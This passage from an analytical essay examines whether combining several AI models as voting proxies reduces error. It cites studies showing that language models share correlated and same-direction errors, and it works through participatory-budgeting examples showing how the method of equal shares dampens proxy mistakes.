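The second pair is the first with a skew of 20 points added to both models. Diversity stays at 100 because it measures how far the models are from each other, not from the truth. The whole skew ends up in the group's error. The third pair is four times as diverse as the second but no more accurate, because its individual models are less accurate. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) warns of this trade-off. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the formula to many other measures of error and still has average bias as a separate term.

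The formula guarantees that a group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, but a group can still do worse than its best member. In the second pair, the model that estimates 60% has a squared error of 100 alone, a quarter of the group's.

### Engineers who make different mistakes

The Columbia trial of engineers fits this arithmetic. Averaging a man's program with a woman's lowers r because the two make different errors. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women's code was less biased, so the averaging does not change b.

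The trial's summary doesn't give the correlations, so this example uses invented ones: 0.5 between two men and 0.2 between a man and a woman. With b and s as before, the expected squared error is 0.078 for the average of two men's programs and 0.064 for the mixed pair's. The reduction of about 17% is worthwhile, but the skew contributes 0.010 to both figures. Averaging more mixed pairs would make the skew a larger share of the remaining error.

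To get this benefit, a company would have to pay for several separate programs and combine their outputs, rather than have a mixed team write one program. Engineers who all build on the same language model would also share a source of error. A proxy developer might therefore gain more by combining different models, if those models make different mistakes.

### How often models make the same mistake

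Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used existing results from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. The average was 60% on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random, and 42% on the second, compared with 13%.

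Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, regardless of how the models were built. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore be becoming more alike.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who were filling the same job and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a language model ranked highest. With 20 employers using 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75^20) if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the result suggests that a voter whom one company's proxy misrepresents can't count on a competitor's proxy to do better.

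Later work on newer models found a similar pattern. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had said, so the task is a little like predicting a public vote. By the formula above, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones, while the comparable figures for people were 4.0 to 5.8.

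Switching to another company's model helps only slightly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families on a mixture of standard tests. On a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also gave 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). Any vote that picks one of the models' answers would also fail on those 17, so its accuracy on the full set can't exceed 94.8%.

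In practice, majority votes often fall well short of that kind of limit. The last row below comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), and the others come from Kohli's three sets of questions.

| Questions | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
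| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a company may not know in advance which model will be best. The nine models averaged 67.5% individually on Kohli's first set, so the vote beat a model chosen at random by an average of 4.5 points. Two other studies are more favourable. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 AI judges to check product descriptions. The panel did better than any single judge, although its 21 votes were worth only about 2.6 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected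 for diversity with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

### When the errors lean the same way

These studies mostly measure correlated errors, which differ from question to question. Skew is easier to see in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability that each of 568 events would happen. All three overestimated it on average, GPT-4o by 12 points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. Averaging the three gives a skew of 11 points, so a user would have done better relying on Claude alone.

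Spiro also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors and concludes that they work like a single forecaster with some noise. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because even sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when an outcome is uncertain. Three forecasters who give 50% to every coin toss, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors. The models' common lean toward "yes" is better evidence of a shared fault.

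In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) found a similar pattern when models made rough numerical estimates, such as how much coffee people drink at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models. The models' average errors were all in the same direction, so combining the models didn't reduce the overall bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold.

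Averaging 30 answers from the same model achieved even less, typically cutting its error by 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no bias would have cut it by at least 74%. Mixing answers from five models of similar accuracy cut the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's own answers. But none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the single most accurate model.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let groups of five copies of a model see each other's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, disagreement within the groups had fallen by 93%, but the error the copies shared had hardly changed. If the millions of debating proxies that Schneier and Sanders imagine ran on the same model, they might likewise reach a consensus without getting any closer to what their voters want. The models were fairly small, though, and worked without extended reasoning, so larger ones might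 benefit more from debate.

Most of these questions have a correct answer, so they provide little direct evidence of political lean. But Li and Yu's surveys and *PoliticsBench* both suggest that models from different companies tend to share a lean, so a panel of them would mostly average estimates that err in the same direction.

### Models with different politics

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall urges AI companies to "offer a range of ideologically diverse models" from which users can choose. This differs from averaging because each person still uses one model. The hope is that the model's default will be close to the user's own view, so its pull will do little harm.

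The benefit depends on how strong the user's views are. Suppose the model's default makes up a fifth of a proxy's answer (w = 0.2). For someone who fully supports a measure, the proxy's answer is 90% support if the default is 50%, and the correct 100% if the default is 100%. For someone whose support is only 60%, the answers are 58% and 68%. Partisan models would therefore represent committed partisans better but exaggerate the views of people who only lean toward a side.

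Many people also hold both left-wing and right-wing views, so neither kind of model would suit them fully. They could be worse off than with today's models, since Dierking and colleagues found that tuning a model toward one side can make it worse at following the other side's principles.

Hall also wants variety because he imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder proxy votes. Companies and activists could then study those systems and word their proposals to suit them, instead of persuading millions of investors. A wider range of models would make this harder, but only if the models reacted differently to the same wording. Left-wing and right-wing versions of one model could share every weakness that isn't political, such as the tendency Gudiño and colleagues found in Brazil to pick the first option on a list. The models would therefore need to differ in their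 training as well as their politics.

The proposal seems useful for people with strong and consistent views, if they can find out which way each model leans. Lowering w would help everyone else more than offering a choice of defaults would.

### From ballots to a city budget

The vote-counting rule can also affect how much the proxies' errors change the result. Researchers have studied this in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which local projects a city should fund.

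Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, compared AI ballots with those of 180 students who had voted on 24 imaginary projects in Zurich. In the main version, each voter picked five projects. Without personal information, GPT-4's ballots shared roughly 1.5 of the five picks with the matching student's, compared with about one by chance. With a description of the student's preferred district, project type and attitude to cost, the overlap rose to about 2.3.

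The collective result was better than the individual ballots suggest, evidently because some individual errors cancelled out. With the personal descriptions, GPT-4's overall ranking put about 77% of pairs of projects in the same order as the students' ranking, up from 70% without them. A preference for transport projects did not cancel out, though the descriptions weakened it.

Like the Columbia twins, the AI voters varied too little. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, students approved anywhere from two to all 24, but GPT-4's ballots clustered around five. When Yang and colleagues raised the model's randomness setting to increase variety, the ballots differed much more from one another, but the overall ranking moved slightly further from the students' ranking. In terms of the diversity formula, the extra variety came with extra individual error. GPT-4 and Llama 2,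 the other model they tested, are now old, so the exact scores matter less than this pattern.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) compares AI ballots with people's own. In 2023, residents of Aarau in Switzerland voted on 33 projects, and 505 of the voters had also filled in a survey about themselves. Six language models used the survey answers to vote in their place. For each pair of options where a person preferred one to the other, the researchers checked whether the AI ballot showed the same preference. They did the same for a practice vote in the survey and for American presidential elections.

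| Vote | Options | Preferences matched |
|---|---|---|
| American elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, practice vote | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 5.7% |

The last figure is close to chance. A ballot that picked one of the 33 projects at random would match about 3% of a person's preferences, and one that picked three would match about 9%. These proxies were close to useless as delegates for individual residents. But the projects that won on the proxies' votes often matched the real winners, especially under a counting rule called the method of equal shares.

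### How equal shares works

Participatory budgeting usually funds projects in order of popularity, skipping any the city can no longer afford. The method of equal shares instead divides the budget equally among the voters. Voters can spend their share only on projects they voted for, and a project wins if its supporters have enough left to pay for it.

In a hypothetical vote, 100 voters share a budget of 100,000 francs, or 1,000 francs each. The proposed projects are two cycle paths and two playgrounds, each costing 40,000 francs. The same 52 voters support both cycle paths, and the other 48 support both playgrounds.

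- The usual rule funds both cycle paths, and the 48 playground supporters get nothing.
- Under equal shares, the cyclists have 52,000 francs between them. They pay for one path and can't afford the second. The playground supporters have 48,000 francs and pay for one playground.

Now suppose AI proxies cast the votes and mistake three cyclists for playground supporters, leaving 49 cyclists and 51 playground supporters. The usual rule funds both playgrounds and no cycle path, so three errors have changed every winner. Equal shares still funds one of each, though larger errors can change its result too. If the proxies misread 13 cyclists, the remaining 39 can't pay for a path.

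In the Aarau data, Majumdar and colleagues compared the winners chosen by AI ballots with those chosen by human ballots. Equal shares and another proportional rule, Phragmén's, produced an average match of 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than under the usual rule. Part of that advantage is an artefact, because equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects and longer lists of winners overlap more by chance. A rule that picked five of 33 projects at random would match about 13% of the pairings between a real winner and a real loser, while one that picked 16 would match about 26%. When the researchers counted only as many equal-shares winners as the usual rule had produced, the advantage fell to 22.8%. They advise caution about the comparison.

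They attribute the remaining advantage to cheap projects, which need few supporters and so tend to win even when many ballots change. In one test, 84% of the equal-shares winners stayed the same after 80% of the voters had dropped out. That stability is reassuring if the changes come from AI errors. But it could also hide how little the proxies know about their voters, since random ballots might elect many of the cheap projects too. Running the count with random ballots would show how much of the 69.9% is due to the proxies' knowledge of their voters.

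The study makes a better case for having AI proxies vote for people who abstain than for replacing voters. Majumdar and colleagues removed people who seemed likely to abstain because they were less engaged in politics, which changed the winners. They then had AI vote for up to three-quarters of those people. Under equal shares, this restored up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the result with everyone voting than AI votes for randomly chosen people did.

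Equal shares also works only where there can be several winners. Referendums and votes on shareholder proposals each have a single outcome, so a skew of a few points can still decide them.

### When one person's choice matters

Averaging is useful for estimating a single fact or reaching a collective result. But opposite errors can cancel in the total, as they did in Qi and colleagues' simulated election, and still leave many people misrepresented.

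An accurate average can also be wrong for an individual. Suppose a hospital combines many models and correctly learns that 80% of patients similar to one in intensive care would refuse a treatment. If it withholds the treatment from all such patients, it will go against the wishes of one in five. Adding more models can't fix this, because the hospital is missing information about the individual patient.

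A panel of models may be more useful to one person as a warning. Different models disagree more often than repeated runs of one model do, so a proxy could ask its voter when the models disagree. It would still miss mistakes that all the models make. On Kohli's first set of 1,000 questions, all nine models gave the same answer to 319, and about 9% of those answers were wrong.
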